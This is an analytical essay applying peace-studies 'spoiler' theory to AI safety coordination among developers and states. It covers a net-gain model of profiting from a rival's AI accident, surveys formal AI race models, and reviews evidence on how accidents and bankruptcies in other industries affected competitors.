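# Spoilers in AI safety coordination: actors who gain when rivals have accidents

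## What a spoiler is

In research on civil wars, a spoiler is a party that works to wreck a peace settlement because the settlement threatens its interests. Applying the idea to AI relies on analogy, but something similar could happen when companies or states try to agree on how to develop AI safely. An AI developer may win customers or pull ahead when a rival's system fails, which gives it less reason to want the shared information and common rules that make failures rarer. It is harder to establish whether such gains lead anyone to undermine an agreement. Relevant evidence comes from research on peace processes, the history of arms control, studies of accidents in other industries, and recent writing on AI governance.

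Suppose three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are negotiating a safety agreement. Each would report serious failures of its systems to the other two and hold back any new model until it had passed a common set of tests. Alder and Birch both sell to hospitals. If Birch's system gave dangerous dosing advice, some of Birch's hospitals would switch to Alder.

Alder is therefore a *beneficiary*, meaning an actor that gains from another's accident, whether or not it does anything to cause one or to weaken safety efforts. We can't infer from this what Alder wants. It may want the agreement more than the other two do, perhaps because it expects an accident at Birch to frighten hospitals away from AI altogether, or because it suspects that the next accident will be its own.

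Now suppose Alder announces that it will not sign. Alder is then a *holdout*, an actor that openly declines to join an agreement, for whatever reason. The reason might be cost, a lawyer's warning about competition law, or distrust of Cedar. Alder's absence could leave the agreement too weak to be worth having, but Alder has done nothing to it except stay out.

Alder might instead stay in the negotiations and argue that the draft is bad. An honest objector can have serious grounds. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes several that could concern states: joint safety research may make AI systems more capable as a side effect, help a rival more than oneself, require disclosing secrets about strategic technology, or give malicious participants a chance to do harm. Companies could raise versions of most of these. An objection that also suits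 the objector's commercial interest deserves close examination, but the other parties can still answer it or change the draft.

Finally, suppose Alder leaks Birch's confidential failure reports to the press, expecting Birch to walk out. Alder does this because a working agreement would end the advantage it gains from Birch's failures. Alder is now a *spoiler*: an actor that works to undermine an agreement, or a serious attempt at one, because its success would threaten the actor's interests. Calling Alder a spoiler requires separate evidence of its conduct and its motive. Alder's commercial interest was the same in all four versions, so that interest cannot by itself identify a spoiler.

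### Stedman's definition

The standard definition of a spoiler comes from *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, by the political scientist Stephen John Stedman (1997). He defined spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace "threatens their power, worldview, and interests" and who use violence to undermine it. He wanted to know why some peace agreements had ended in disasters far worse than the wars they were supposed to stop. Rwanda's three-year civil war had killed about 10,000 people by the time the parties signed the Arusha Accords in August 1993. The genocide that followed in 1994 killed more than 800,000 in under three months. In Angola, about 300,000 people died after the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of the 1992 election and went back to war. These figures come from a revised version of the article, Stedman (2000), which concluded that the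 outcome depended above all on the custodians, the outside bodies that oversee an agreement and respond to attempts to undermine it.

Stedman also claimed that spoilers exist only when there is a peace process to undermine. A civil war has rebels, bandits and warlords, but it has no spoilers until at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement. This is partly a matter of definition and partly a causal claim. A negotiated peace usually has losers, the parties rarely come to value peace at the same time, and a settlement gives those who dislike its terms something to attack.

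Three things change when the idea is applied to AI. The first is that there is no war. A faction that disarms in a civil war may leave its members defenceless against people who will kill them, and much of the extreme behaviour that Stedman studied makes sense only because of that danger. A company that reports a failure risks lawsuits and the loss of customers and perhaps its lead. Those stakes are large enough to motivate foul play, though companies are less likely to fight to the death over them. Between states that regard AI as a military technology, the stakes may be closer to those in the civil wars Stedman studied.

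AI safety coordination also involves little violence, which makes Stedman's definition harder to apply. In that definition, violence separated spoiling from ordinary political opposition, and observers could see it. *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace*, from the Israeli security research institute INSS, notes that opponents of a peace agreement in a democracy who lack the capacity to use force may turn to institutions, legal mechanisms or the media instead. A spoiler in AI would probably do the same. But honest objectors also use lobbying, litigation and press briefings, so identifying spoilers has to rely on evidence of purpose where Stedman could rely on violence.

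The last change is that there is often no signed agreement. Most attempts at common rules for AI have stopped well short of a binding text, so applying Stedman's threshold strictly would leave hardly any spoilers. The definition above therefore includes "a serious attempt" at an agreement. Stedman's own test suggests that an attempt should count as serious only if at least two parties whose participation matters have publicly committed to working out common terms. Public appeals do not meet this standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites several in its survey, including a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. A developer that ignored the letter was not a spoiler, because the leading developers had not committed to negotiating a pause.

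### What there is to undermine

Safety coordination here means any arrangement in which competing AI developers or states share safety information, accept common rules or limit development together. The lightest form is incident sharing, in which developers tell one another, or a trusted third party, about failures and near misses. Common testing standards are more demanding, because a developer must put its models through checks it did not choose. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025, and the Hiroshima Process had produced an international code of conduct for developers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) described international coordination up to that time as defining risks and setting voluntary standards. Several proposals in 2026 called for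 a joint slowdown, which would go much further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses how states might limit the size of new training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. The limit could range from mild to a full stop, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. A treaty could contain any of these measures and would legally bind states.

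Members can damage these arrangements in different ways. A member can deprive an incident-sharing scheme of useful information by reporting only trivial failures, or discourage others from reporting by using their reports in sales pitches. It can push for a testing standard that its own models pass easily, or hide training runs during a slowdown. A signatory that quietly ignores a voluntary code may be undermining it on purpose or may never have taken it very seriously, and the two look much the same from outside.

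### Position, number, type and locus

Stedman sorted spoilers along four dimensions. One is *position*, which is whether the spoiler is inside or outside the agreement. UNITA, Savimbi's rebel movement in Angola, was an inside spoiler. It signed the Bicesse Accords in 1991 and returned to war after losing the election the following year. The Committee for the Defense of the Revolution (CDR), a party of Hutu extremists in Rwanda, was an outside spoiler. It had no part in the Arusha Accords and committed genocide to stop them from taking effect. Stedman explained that inside spoilers tend to use stealth because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. They must comply enough to convince others of their goodwill, but not so much that they lose the ability to fight.

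This part of the theory is probably the easiest to apply to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries may sign safety agreements while secretly continuing development through classified programmes or private companies, and notes that a country benefits when others restrict dangerous capabilities and it does not. A state that signed an agreement and secretly broke it would be acting like Stedman's inside spoilers. The passage describes an incentive but gives no example of a state acting on it.

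The *number* of spoilers matters because pressure on one can help another. In Rwanda there were two: President Juvénal Habyarimana, who had signed the Arusha Accords but was not carrying them out, and the CDR, which attacked the accords from outside. The United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to put pressure on Habyarimana, but this encouraged the CDR, which wanted the peacekeepers gone.

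*Type* refers mainly to a spoiler's goals, and secondarily to how committed it is to them. A limited spoiler wants something bounded, such as redress of a grievance or a share of power, though that goal may still be non-negotiable. RENAMO, the rebel movement in Mozambique, stalled on its commitments and threatened to boycott the elections, but it eventually disarmed and accepted defeat at the polls. A total spoiler wants exclusive power and will not compromise; Stedman's example is the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. He placed the greedy spoiler between these two, with goals that grow when the costs and risks are low and shrink when they are high, and he classed UNITA as greedy. Most commercial behaviour looks greedy in this sense, because companies respond to costs. It is harder to think of a company that no incentive could move, although a government or founder convinced that the first to build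 a decisive AI system will dominate everyone else might come close.

*Locus* refers to whether the leader or the followers drive the spoiling. In Rhodesia, according to Stedman, a negotiated settlement became possible only once Abel Muzorewa had replaced Ian Smith, which suggests that the obstacle was the leader. President Habyarimana may instead have stalled because he feared that his own followers would attack him if he complied. Analysts at the time disagreed. US officials close to events saw no split between him and the extremists, so they assumed that he could bring his followers along if he chose to. Similarly, the chief executive of an AI company might sincerely want an agreement that the company's investors, or the defence ministry that buys its products, would not tolerate.

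Stedman matched each type with a way of handling it, ranging from concessions to force, so choosing the right response depends on identifying the type correctly. He acknowledged that this is hard. A party that signs an agreement and then fails to carry it out may be afraid to trust an adversary with its security, may want the agreement to survive but on better terms, or may have signed for tactical reasons and never meant to comply. If Cedar joined the agreement with Alder and Birch and then filed its incident reports late and with little detail, all three explanations would fit. The evidence for the typology is also fairly narrow. Stedman tested it on five cases from the 1990s, all with the United Nations as the main custodian, and he called his findings provisional.

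### Objections to the concept

*The Perils of Profiling* (2007), by Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major, argues that opportunity and relative power explain more than a party's type does. A party undermines a settlement when the balance of power lets it expect to do better that way, and its supposed type largely reflects what it has the power to do. A defender of Stedman can reply that his greedy type already takes likely losses and risks into account, so the dispute is only about the two ends of the scale, and whether some parties keep fixed goals however great the losses or risks. For AI, the objection seems to have practical force even if Stedman is right about Cambodia. Outsiders can find out with reasonable confidence who would profit from an agreement's failure and whether the agreement could survive one member's cheating, but they have much less access to what a board or a ministry ultimately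 wants.

Marie-Joëlle Zahar objects that spoilers do not come in fixed types. In a chapter of *Challenges to peacebuilding*, a book on spoilers edited by Newman and Richmond (2006), she asked when parties that have already joined a peace agreement turn to violence. She concluded that they do so when their reasons for accepting peace no longer hold, which can happen because of how others carry out the agreement. After Lebanon's civil war, the Ta'if Agreement promised Christians and Muslims a share in decisions. The mostly Muslim members of the government then overrode strong Christian opposition on matters such as the electoral law, and Christian parties boycotted the first post-war elections, in 1992. The boycott alone might have led an observer to call those parties spoilers, but Zahar saw them as members of the agreement who had lost their say in decisions.

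Zahar and Stedman disagree less than it first appears. Stedman listed fear among the possible motives for cheating and allowed that a party's type can change with its leadership, while Zahar accepted that some signatories deceive from the start. But when a party breaks its word, Stedman's custodian examines that party, whereas Zahar's would also examine the agreement and its own conduct. In the AI case, before accusing Cedar over its thin reports, Zahar's custodian would ask whether Birch had misused the earlier, fuller ones.

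Newman and Richmond were more suspicious of the word. In their introduction they argued that calling a group a spoiler may serve a political agenda, either as a way of continuing the conflict or in the interest of third parties, because using the label assumes that the peace process is fair. Sometimes it is unfair, and then what outsiders see as spoiling may look to the people involved like a legitimate attempt to get a better settlement. They held that any party can spoil, and that researchers should study "tactics, not actors". *Peace Building and Spoilers* (Newman and Richmond, 2006) added that parties labelled as spoilers may have rational objections to the terms and may be trying to improve the process. At the workshops for the book, however, some contributors held that a spoiler is easy enough to identify by its stance against a peace process.

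This criticism applies to AI almost unchanged. The largest developers, or the states that host them, could write safety rules that suit themselves and then call every smaller company or poorer country that resists a spoiler. A misused word may still name something real, and people do sometimes wreck agreements deliberately, but the burden of proof is on whoever uses the word. They need evidence of what the actor did and why, and its opposition to the agreement is not evidence of either.

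Roger Mac Ginty, writing on Northern Ireland in the same volume, showed that people can do a lot of damage to a peace process without trying to wreck it. He called this accidental spoiling. Feuds between loyalist gangs were about territory, egos and the proceeds of crime, and had hardly anything to do with the 1998 Belfast Agreement. Yet they killed more than a dozen people and, along with a general rise in crime, led many supporters of the agreement to doubt the peace it had brought. The deliberate wreckers achieved rather little. The Real IRA, a splinter group that rejected the agreement, killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh in August 1998, and the attack turned nationalist and republican opinion against the group.

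Mac Ginty also described peaceful spoiling, and his main example is difficult for any definition that doesn't require violence. The Democratic Unionist Party boycotted the talks, campaigned against the Belfast Agreement, won the most seats in the 2003 Assembly elections and then refused to share power unless the other parties renegotiated. It blocked the agreement openly and with voters' support. Mac Ginty conceded that "spoiler" seems the wrong word for democratic politics, although the effect was similar. He said that including mainstream parties that had only stalled would stretch the term "to the point of distortion". An AI company that campaigned publicly against a treaty and won would raise the same difficulty, and "opponent" is the safer description unless there is evidence of something beyond argument and votes.

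The definition used here excludes accidental spoiling because the actor does not intend to undermine anything, though it may be the more common danger. A developer whose model fails badly during negotiations could set the talks back further than a rival who wanted them to collapse, and the other parties would be mistaken to treat that failure as a betrayal.

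## How a rival's accident becomes a gain

Besides winning some of Birch's hospitals after a dosing failure, Alder may pull ahead while Birch deals with the investigation, hire Birch's researchers, attract its investors and have more say in the rules that follow. But the accident will also harm Alder, which may lose more than it gains. Even if Alder gains overall, it may still be better off with a safety agreement than without one.

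### Customers, time, staff and capital

Hospitals that drop Birch still have to calculate doses. Alder gains if they switch to it, but some will choose Cedar and others will go back to working without AI. The split probably depends on whether they blame Birch or the technology. Contracts can matter more than single sales because they last. If a health ministry excludes Birch from a tender, the winner may hold the contract long after most people have forgotten the accident. Rival states can gain in the same way when third countries are deciding whose systems to buy.

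An investigation also delays Birch. Suppose Birch releases nothing for six months while regulators find out what went wrong, and Alder keeps working. Those months are worth a lot if being first is an advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several reasons why it might be. The first company to develop a technology can take a larger share of the market, make it costly for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and research talent before its competitors do. The paper also describes advantages of entering later. A follower can copy the leader's research, learn from how the market responded and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some of the research it cites finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If so, a few months' lead would be worth little. A follower can also learn from the leader's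 accident without having one itself.

Staff and capital may move for similar reasons. Researchers may not want to stay at a company under investigation, and an investor who still believes in AI may sell Birch and buy Alder. A serious enough accident could instead convince investors that the whole industry is riskier than they had thought, and Alder would then pay more for its next round of funding.

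### Rules and political standing

Accidents often lead to new rules, and rules rarely cost every firm the same. Suppose that after Birch's failure the government requires every medical AI system to pass an audit costing $50 million. Alder, which sells to thousands of hospitals, can spread the cost, but Cedar, which sells to forty, may have to leave the market. Alder gains from the rule even though it also pays for an audit.

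The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs by more, because the rivals then produce less and prices rise. The rivals don't have to go out of business. Salop and Scheffman contrasted this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss and hopes to recover the money once its competitors have gone.

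Their argument implies that a firm that gains from a rival's accident isn't always a spoiler, because supporting safety rules may be its best way to exploit the accident. Alder could campaign for strict audits because they would hurt Cedar or because it thinks unaudited dosing tools kill people, and the campaign might look much the same either way. Its position on exemptions for small firms, or on a cheaper but equally thorough audit, would be better evidence of its motive than its support for audits in general.

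Political standing affects who writes the rules. After the accident, ministers may consult Alder and stop talking to Birch. Similarly, a state whose rival has had an accident could have a stronger claim to propose terms at international talks. This advantage is easily lost if the company or state then has an accident of its own.

### The net gain

For any one actor, the net gain from a rival's accident can be written as

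G = sV + T − qB − eH

V is the business lost by the firm that had the accident, and s is the share this actor captures. T is the value of the lead time the actor gains, including any lead added by new staff and capital. B is the loss from industry-wide distrust or regulation, and q is the share of B that reaches this actor. H is the damage from the accident itself, and e is the share of H the actor bears. Good political standing helps mainly by lowering q, since a company that ministers trust may escape the harshest rules.

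The terms sV and T make up the *competitive effect*, which is what rivals gain when a firm has an accident and loses customers, contracts or its lead to them. The term qB is the *contagion effect*, which is what rivals lose when the accident lowers trust in the whole industry or results in rules for every firm. Researchers have measured both effects in other industries, but the figures below are invented.

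Suppose Birch has an accident and loses $10 billion of business, and Alder captures 30% of it, or $3 billion. The lead time Alder gains is worth another $1 billion. Distrust and regulation cost the industry $20 billion, and Alder bears a tenth of that, or $2 billion. The accident also does $5 billion of direct damage, and Alder bears 2% of that, or $0.1 billion. Alder's net gain is 3 + 1 − 2 − 0.1 = $1.9 billion.

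If a quarter of the industry-wide loss reaches Alder instead of a tenth, its share of the loss is $5 billion and it ends up $1.1 billion worse off overall. Alder breaks even when q, the share of the loss that reaches it, is 0.195. It would have trouble predicting whether q will be above or below that value, because q depends on how the public and the government interpret the accident.

A firm's size affects both s and q. A large company can readily take over Birch's customers, but it also has the most business to lose if people stop trusting AI. A firm with little AI revenue and the capacity to expand quickly would lose less from contagion, so it may gain more than the market leader.

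The damage term has little effect in this example because Alder bears only 2% of the damage. With the other figures unchanged, the accident would have to do $100 billion of damage to cancel Alder's gain. Pooled liability, under which every firm in an industry helps pay for damage caused by any one of them, would raise Alder's share. A catastrophe that reached everyone would raise it much further, and no number of hospital contracts would offset Alder's losses. The accidents that benefit rivals are therefore likely to be moderate in size, serious enough to move customers but contained enough that most of the damage falls on the firm that had the accident and its users.

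### Other beneficiaries

A rival state may gain relative power, which is hard to express in dollars. A government that regards AI as a military technology might put a high value on a year's delay to its rival's programme. But it might also bear much more of the damage from an accident than a commercial competitor would. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give the example of an AI system that analyses intelligence, wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends a pre-emptive strike. The rival state would be the target of that strike.

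Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone can run them. They should gain from an accident that exposes the risks of depending on a central provider. If patient records leaked from Birch's servers, for example, a hospital could switch to an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. But an accident in which criminals misuse a powerful model could hurt open-weight developers badly, because governments might respond by restricting the publication of weights. Companies that keep their models closed would then gain.

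Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later for less. A trader who has shorted only Birch gains if Birch's price falls, whatever happens to Alder. A trader who has shorted the whole sector also gains from contagion, so q is in effect negative for that trader. Such a trader has no customers to lose and little reason to care how the industry recovers.

Firms that sell testing, auditing, insurance or monitoring may also gain from general alarm, since it increases demand for what they sell. A developer that markets itself as the careful one may gain too, if customers believe it. Campaigners for stricter rules gain attention and may look vindicated. But benefiting from accidents doesn't mean that these groups want them, and safety coordination would usually serve them well too. Common testing standards create steady work for testers, and coordination gives campaigners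 the safer AI they want.

### When a gain is a reason to spoil

Safety coordination makes a rival's accident less likely, so it takes away part of a beneficiary's expected gain. It also does things that the beneficiary wants, such as making its own accidents less likely. Undermining an agreement pays only if

d × G > C + K

where d is the fall in the rival's accident risk that coordination would bring, C is what coordination is worth to the actor in other ways, and K is the expected cost of being caught.

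Alder's net gain from an accident at Birch is $1.9 billion. If an agreement to coordinate reduces the probability of that accident by ten percentage points, it costs Alder 0.10 × 1.9 = $0.19 billion in expected gains. If it also reduces the probability of an accident at Alder by two points, and such an accident would cost Alder $15 billion, it saves Alder 0.02 × 15 = $0.30 billion in expected losses. Alder is $0.11 billion better off with the agreement, so it should support the agreement even if it could wreck it with no risk of discovery.

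The answer changes if Alder is very confident in its own systems. Suppose it thinks coordination would cut its own risk by only half a percentage point, which is worth $75 million. Wrecking the agreement would then be worth $115 million before any penalty. A one-in-four chance of losing $500 million in fines and lost business would be just enough to deter it. Deterrence is easier if the attempt might fail, because Alder would risk the penalty whether or not the agreement collapsed. This calculation depends on Alder's belief about its own safety, and if Alder overrates its precautions, it will underestimate what it gains from the agreement.

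The inequality is a necessary condition for spoiling, but many actors that meet it will never try. Their staff may refuse to help, or may report them, and their executives may think spoiling is wrong. The condition also treats a company as a single decision-maker. A sales director whose bonus depends on winning hospital contracts would gain from the captured business but bear little of the industry-wide loss, so spoiling might appeal to the director even when it would hurt the company.

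### Who bears the damage in race models

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of AI races, mostly to find out when competitors neglect safety. The models' assumptions about who suffers from a disaster largely determine whether anyone in them could gain from a rival's accident.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team receives 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's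 success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity leads the teams to cut corners. Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or the other's. The probability of disaster is 50% at enmity 1 and zero at enmity 0.5. With five teams at enmity 1, it rises to 80%. Yet none of these teams would gain from a rival's disaster. If a rival is about to win, a disaster changes a team's payoff from 1 minus enmity to 0, which is a loss at any enmity below 1 and makes no difference at exactly 1. Armstrong and colleagues noted that enmity could exceed 1, in which case a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory and so would gain from one, but they left that case out of their analysis.

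Later models often keep this restriction. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that loses safely gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, and that advantage can be at most 1. Stafford and colleagues assumed that a disaster costs both states more than losing the race would, and acknowledged that this limits the scope of their analysis. They found that a trailing state will usually avoid deploying a risky technology if the rivalry is moderate or if the state is too far behind to have much chance of winning. If the rivalry is intense and the trailing state is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Making the riskiest version of a technology safer can also backfire, because states that had avoided that version may start to use it.

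In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) likewise assumed that a disaster would affect every state. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Letting states see one another's capabilities can reduce the risk, because states with very different capabilities compete less hard, but it can also increase the risk, because closely matched states drastically cut safety to win. In their model, openness is safer than secrecy unless small leads are highly decisive.

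In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University uses a model to show that the risk of a shared disaster may do little to restrain competitors. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. A player that is more careful than its rivals therefore reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer, and in equilibrium everyone matches the player with the greatest appetite for risk. If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, Polborn's formula for one simple case with two competitors gives a probability of catastrophe of about 7% when greater strength brings a moderate advantage, and about 42% when it brings a very large one. With five competitors,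 the 42% figure falls to 32%, because a small increase in strength is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Polborn compares this to gangs fighting for control of a city. Each gang does better by being more violent, but if the violence passes some unknown level, the government cracks down on all of them. Regulation of a whole industry after one firm's accident works similarly. Every firm would prefer the others to be careful, but one firm's restraint does not prevent regulation if another is reckless.

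Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous shared disaster need not deter anyone from deploying first. Suppose a system is worth 10, costs 1 to deploy and has an even chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 100. The side that deploys first expects 5 − 1 − 50 = −46. The side that waits gets none of the prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so it expects −50. Deploying is better by 4, and the gap would be the same if each side stood to lose 1,000. Tan uses "suicide region" for the cases in which actors deploy despite expecting a loss. Liability that falls on the deployer alone would shrink this region, because it would make deploying worse without making waiting worse.

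Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too assumed a common disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. In their model, the risk grows as the most advanced system gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, and when the risk is high, racing no longer is. The two models differ mainly in what waiting achieves. Tan assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses gives safety research time to catch up, and its rival also has reason to avoid the disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

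*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the developer who takes the risk bears the damage. Developers compete over many rounds for market income and a large final prize. An unsafe developer moves faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. It may also be found out in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round while a safe competitor takes the whole market. With the paper's figures, a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 in a normal round and 3 in a round when its rival is found out.

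This is a simple case of the competitive effect, but the safe developer gains only from its rival's exposure. If the rival suffers a setback, the safe developer keeps what it has earned but does not take over the final prize. The model therefore accounts for the rival's lost customers but omits most of the value of its lost lead.

Han and colleagues found that when the race is short and the prize large, unsafe developers take over within a range of risks where everyone would be better off if all were safe. If cutting corners makes development 50% faster, that range runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of a setback. They then modelled setbacks that also destroyed some or all of a safe competitor's earnings. This made little difference in a short race but made unsafe behaviour more common in a long one. Without monitoring, developers that stay safe as long as their competitor does have the advantage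 over unsafe ones once the risk of a setback passes 25%, or 50% if the damage is fully shared.

Sharing the damage can make developers less careful because a safe developer then suffers for its rival's recklessness and can do very little about it, so it gains less from being safe. Bearing part of the damage gives an actor a reason to want its rivals to be safe, but the actor also needs some way to influence them, which common rules or inspections might provide. A larger e in the net-gain formula therefore makes a rival's accident less welcome, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone behaves more safely.

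### Sabotage in contests

These models mostly let competitors choose how carefully they develop their own systems. Workplace research has looked more directly at competitors who harm one another. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), the economist Edward Lazear considered workers competing for a promotion. Because the reward depends on rank, a worker can get ahead either by doing better or by making a colleague do worse. A bigger gap between winners' and losers' pay encourages both, so Lazear argued that firms should sometimes narrow it to limit the harm workers do to one another. This implies that an AI developer's incentive to harm rivals depends on the size of the prize for leading as well as the penalty for foul play.

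Experiments broadly support the theory. Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011) found that both effort and sabotage increased with the gap between the prizes, and that participants sabotaged less when the instructions called it sabotage. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm had participants prepare envelopes for mailing and then assess one another's work. Participants competing for a prize were more likely to mark their rivals down unfairly, and many worked less hard because they expected the same treatment. The stakes in these experiments were small, and the researchers deliberately gave participants an opportunity for sabotage. The results show that people will sometimes harm a competitor to win, but not how often an AI company would do so given the legal and reputational risks.

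The nearest equivalent among the AI race models is in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). In its model, safe developers can slow down an unsafe competitor, for instance by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, but they lose some of their own speed by doing so. Strong enough sanctions can make safe behaviour win out where it would otherwise lose, although sanctions can also hold back innovation when the risks are low. The paper acknowledges that a developer might also interfere with a competitor for bad reasons, for example by launching a cyber-attack to gain speed, but the model allows only safe developers to interfere, and only in response to unsafe conduct.

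## What accidents in other industries did to competitors

Studies of bankruptcies, air crashes, chemical accidents and corporate scandals have found that the affected company's rivals lost on average, but gained in some markets. Comparing those markets with the rest gives some idea of when an AI developer would profit from a competitor's failure.

### Measuring the effect on rivals

Much of this research uses event studies, which estimate how far a piece of news moved a company's share price. The researcher works out how the shares normally move with the stock market, predicts their return on the day of the news, and compares this with what happened. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

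abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

R is the actual return on the company's shares, M is the return on the market, and researchers estimate a and b from earlier data, often about a year of trading. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2 for Alder. If the market falls by 0.5% on the day of Birch's accident, Alder's shares should fall by 0.6%. If Alder's shares rise by 1% instead, the abnormal return is 1.6%. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over an *event window* of a few days, because news can leak early and investors can take time to react.

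Rivals' shares rise after an accident when investors expect the competitive effect to outweigh the contagion effect, and fall when investors expect the opposite. The method shows only the net result, so a return near zero could mean that there was no effect or that a large gain and a large loss cancelled out. It also misses anything investors had already expected, and it can't be used on companies without traded shares.

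### Bankruptcies and market structure

The best-known study of this kind is about bankruptcies rather than accidents. As with an accident, the surviving firms may pick up the failed firm's customers or may be about to suffer from whatever ruined it. *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) found that when a US firm announced its bankruptcy between 1970 and 1989, its competitors lost 1% of their combined value on average. The loss was larger in industries with a lot of debt, and in those where the bankrupt firm's shares had usually moved together with its competitors', which suggests that investors saw the firms as similar.

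In highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained about 2.2%, according to EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, an overview of this research. This is probably because, with only a few firms, each survivor can expect a large share of the lost business (s in the net-gain formula).

An average loss of 1% can add up to a large total because it falls on every competitor at once. In a follow-up by Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija (1997), which EventStudyTools summarises, competitors' shares fell by only 0.56% over three days, but together the competitors lost $3.32 for every dollar that the bankrupt firm lost.

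Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines gained when another airline went bankrupt, while surviving railroads lost, and attributed the difference to market structure. But when United Airlines filed for bankruptcy, shares in American, Continental and Delta fell by 6% to 7%, and Southwest's by 2% to 3%, according to Jindal and Slotegraaf (2023) in *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy*. Perhaps the effect on other airlines varies because investors sometimes blame the failed firm and sometimes blame conditions that all airlines face.

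*Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports that companies paid more for loans in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy filing, although the increase was smaller in concentrated industries. An accident at Birch could therefore raise Alder's borrowing costs.

### Whether customers have somewhere else to go

After an air crash, passengers can switch to another airline or fly less. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate the two responses, using US data from 1978 to 1996. They measured how far each airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had crashed, and then estimated, in effect,

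abnormal return = c + k × overlap

An airline with no overlap can't win any of the crashed airline's passengers, so its return, c, reflects only the general damage to flying. If passengers switch, airlines with more overlap should do better, and k should be positive. The researchers found evidence of both general damage and switching.

With invented values of −0.5% for c and 2% for k, an airline that overlaps completely with the crashed one gains 1.5%, one with no overlap loses 0.5%, and one with 25% overlap breaks even. One crash can therefore help some rivals and hurt others. In the AI example, Alder sells to the same hospitals as Birch and might gain from a dosing failure. A developer that sells only to schools would get none of Birch's customers but might still suffer from the distrust.

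At least one study, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), found that airline accidents had little or no effect on demand, according to the review of earlier work in Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*. If most passengers stay with an airline after an accident, its rivals have few customers to win.

### How alike the rivals look

An accident can also hurt a company's close competitors, because their products tend to resemble its own. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that buyers then valued other German makers' vehicles at $2,057 less on average, and that those makers' annual sales fell by 34.6%. The estimates came from a model of car buyers' preferences and a comparison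 of how different manufacturers fared after the scandal. The damage to the shared German reputation was evidently much larger than any gain from buyers switching from Volkswagen to another German make. Buyers who avoided German cars altogether presumably bought from someone else, so carmakers from other countries may well have benefited.

The toy recalls of 2007 are a smaller-scale example of harm spreading to similar companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products that year. Most of the toy recalls were for high levels of lead, and almost all the affected toys came from China. Freedman and colleagues found that infant and preschool toys from manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% less at Christmas 2007 than two years earlier. A general fall in spending probably doesn't explain this, since video game sales rose by about 43%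 between 2006 and 2007 and book sales held steady. But because the 25% comes from comparing two years, it also reflects anything else that hurt preschool toy sales in 2007. Parents also had some reason to suspect the other manufacturers, which mostly produced in China too.

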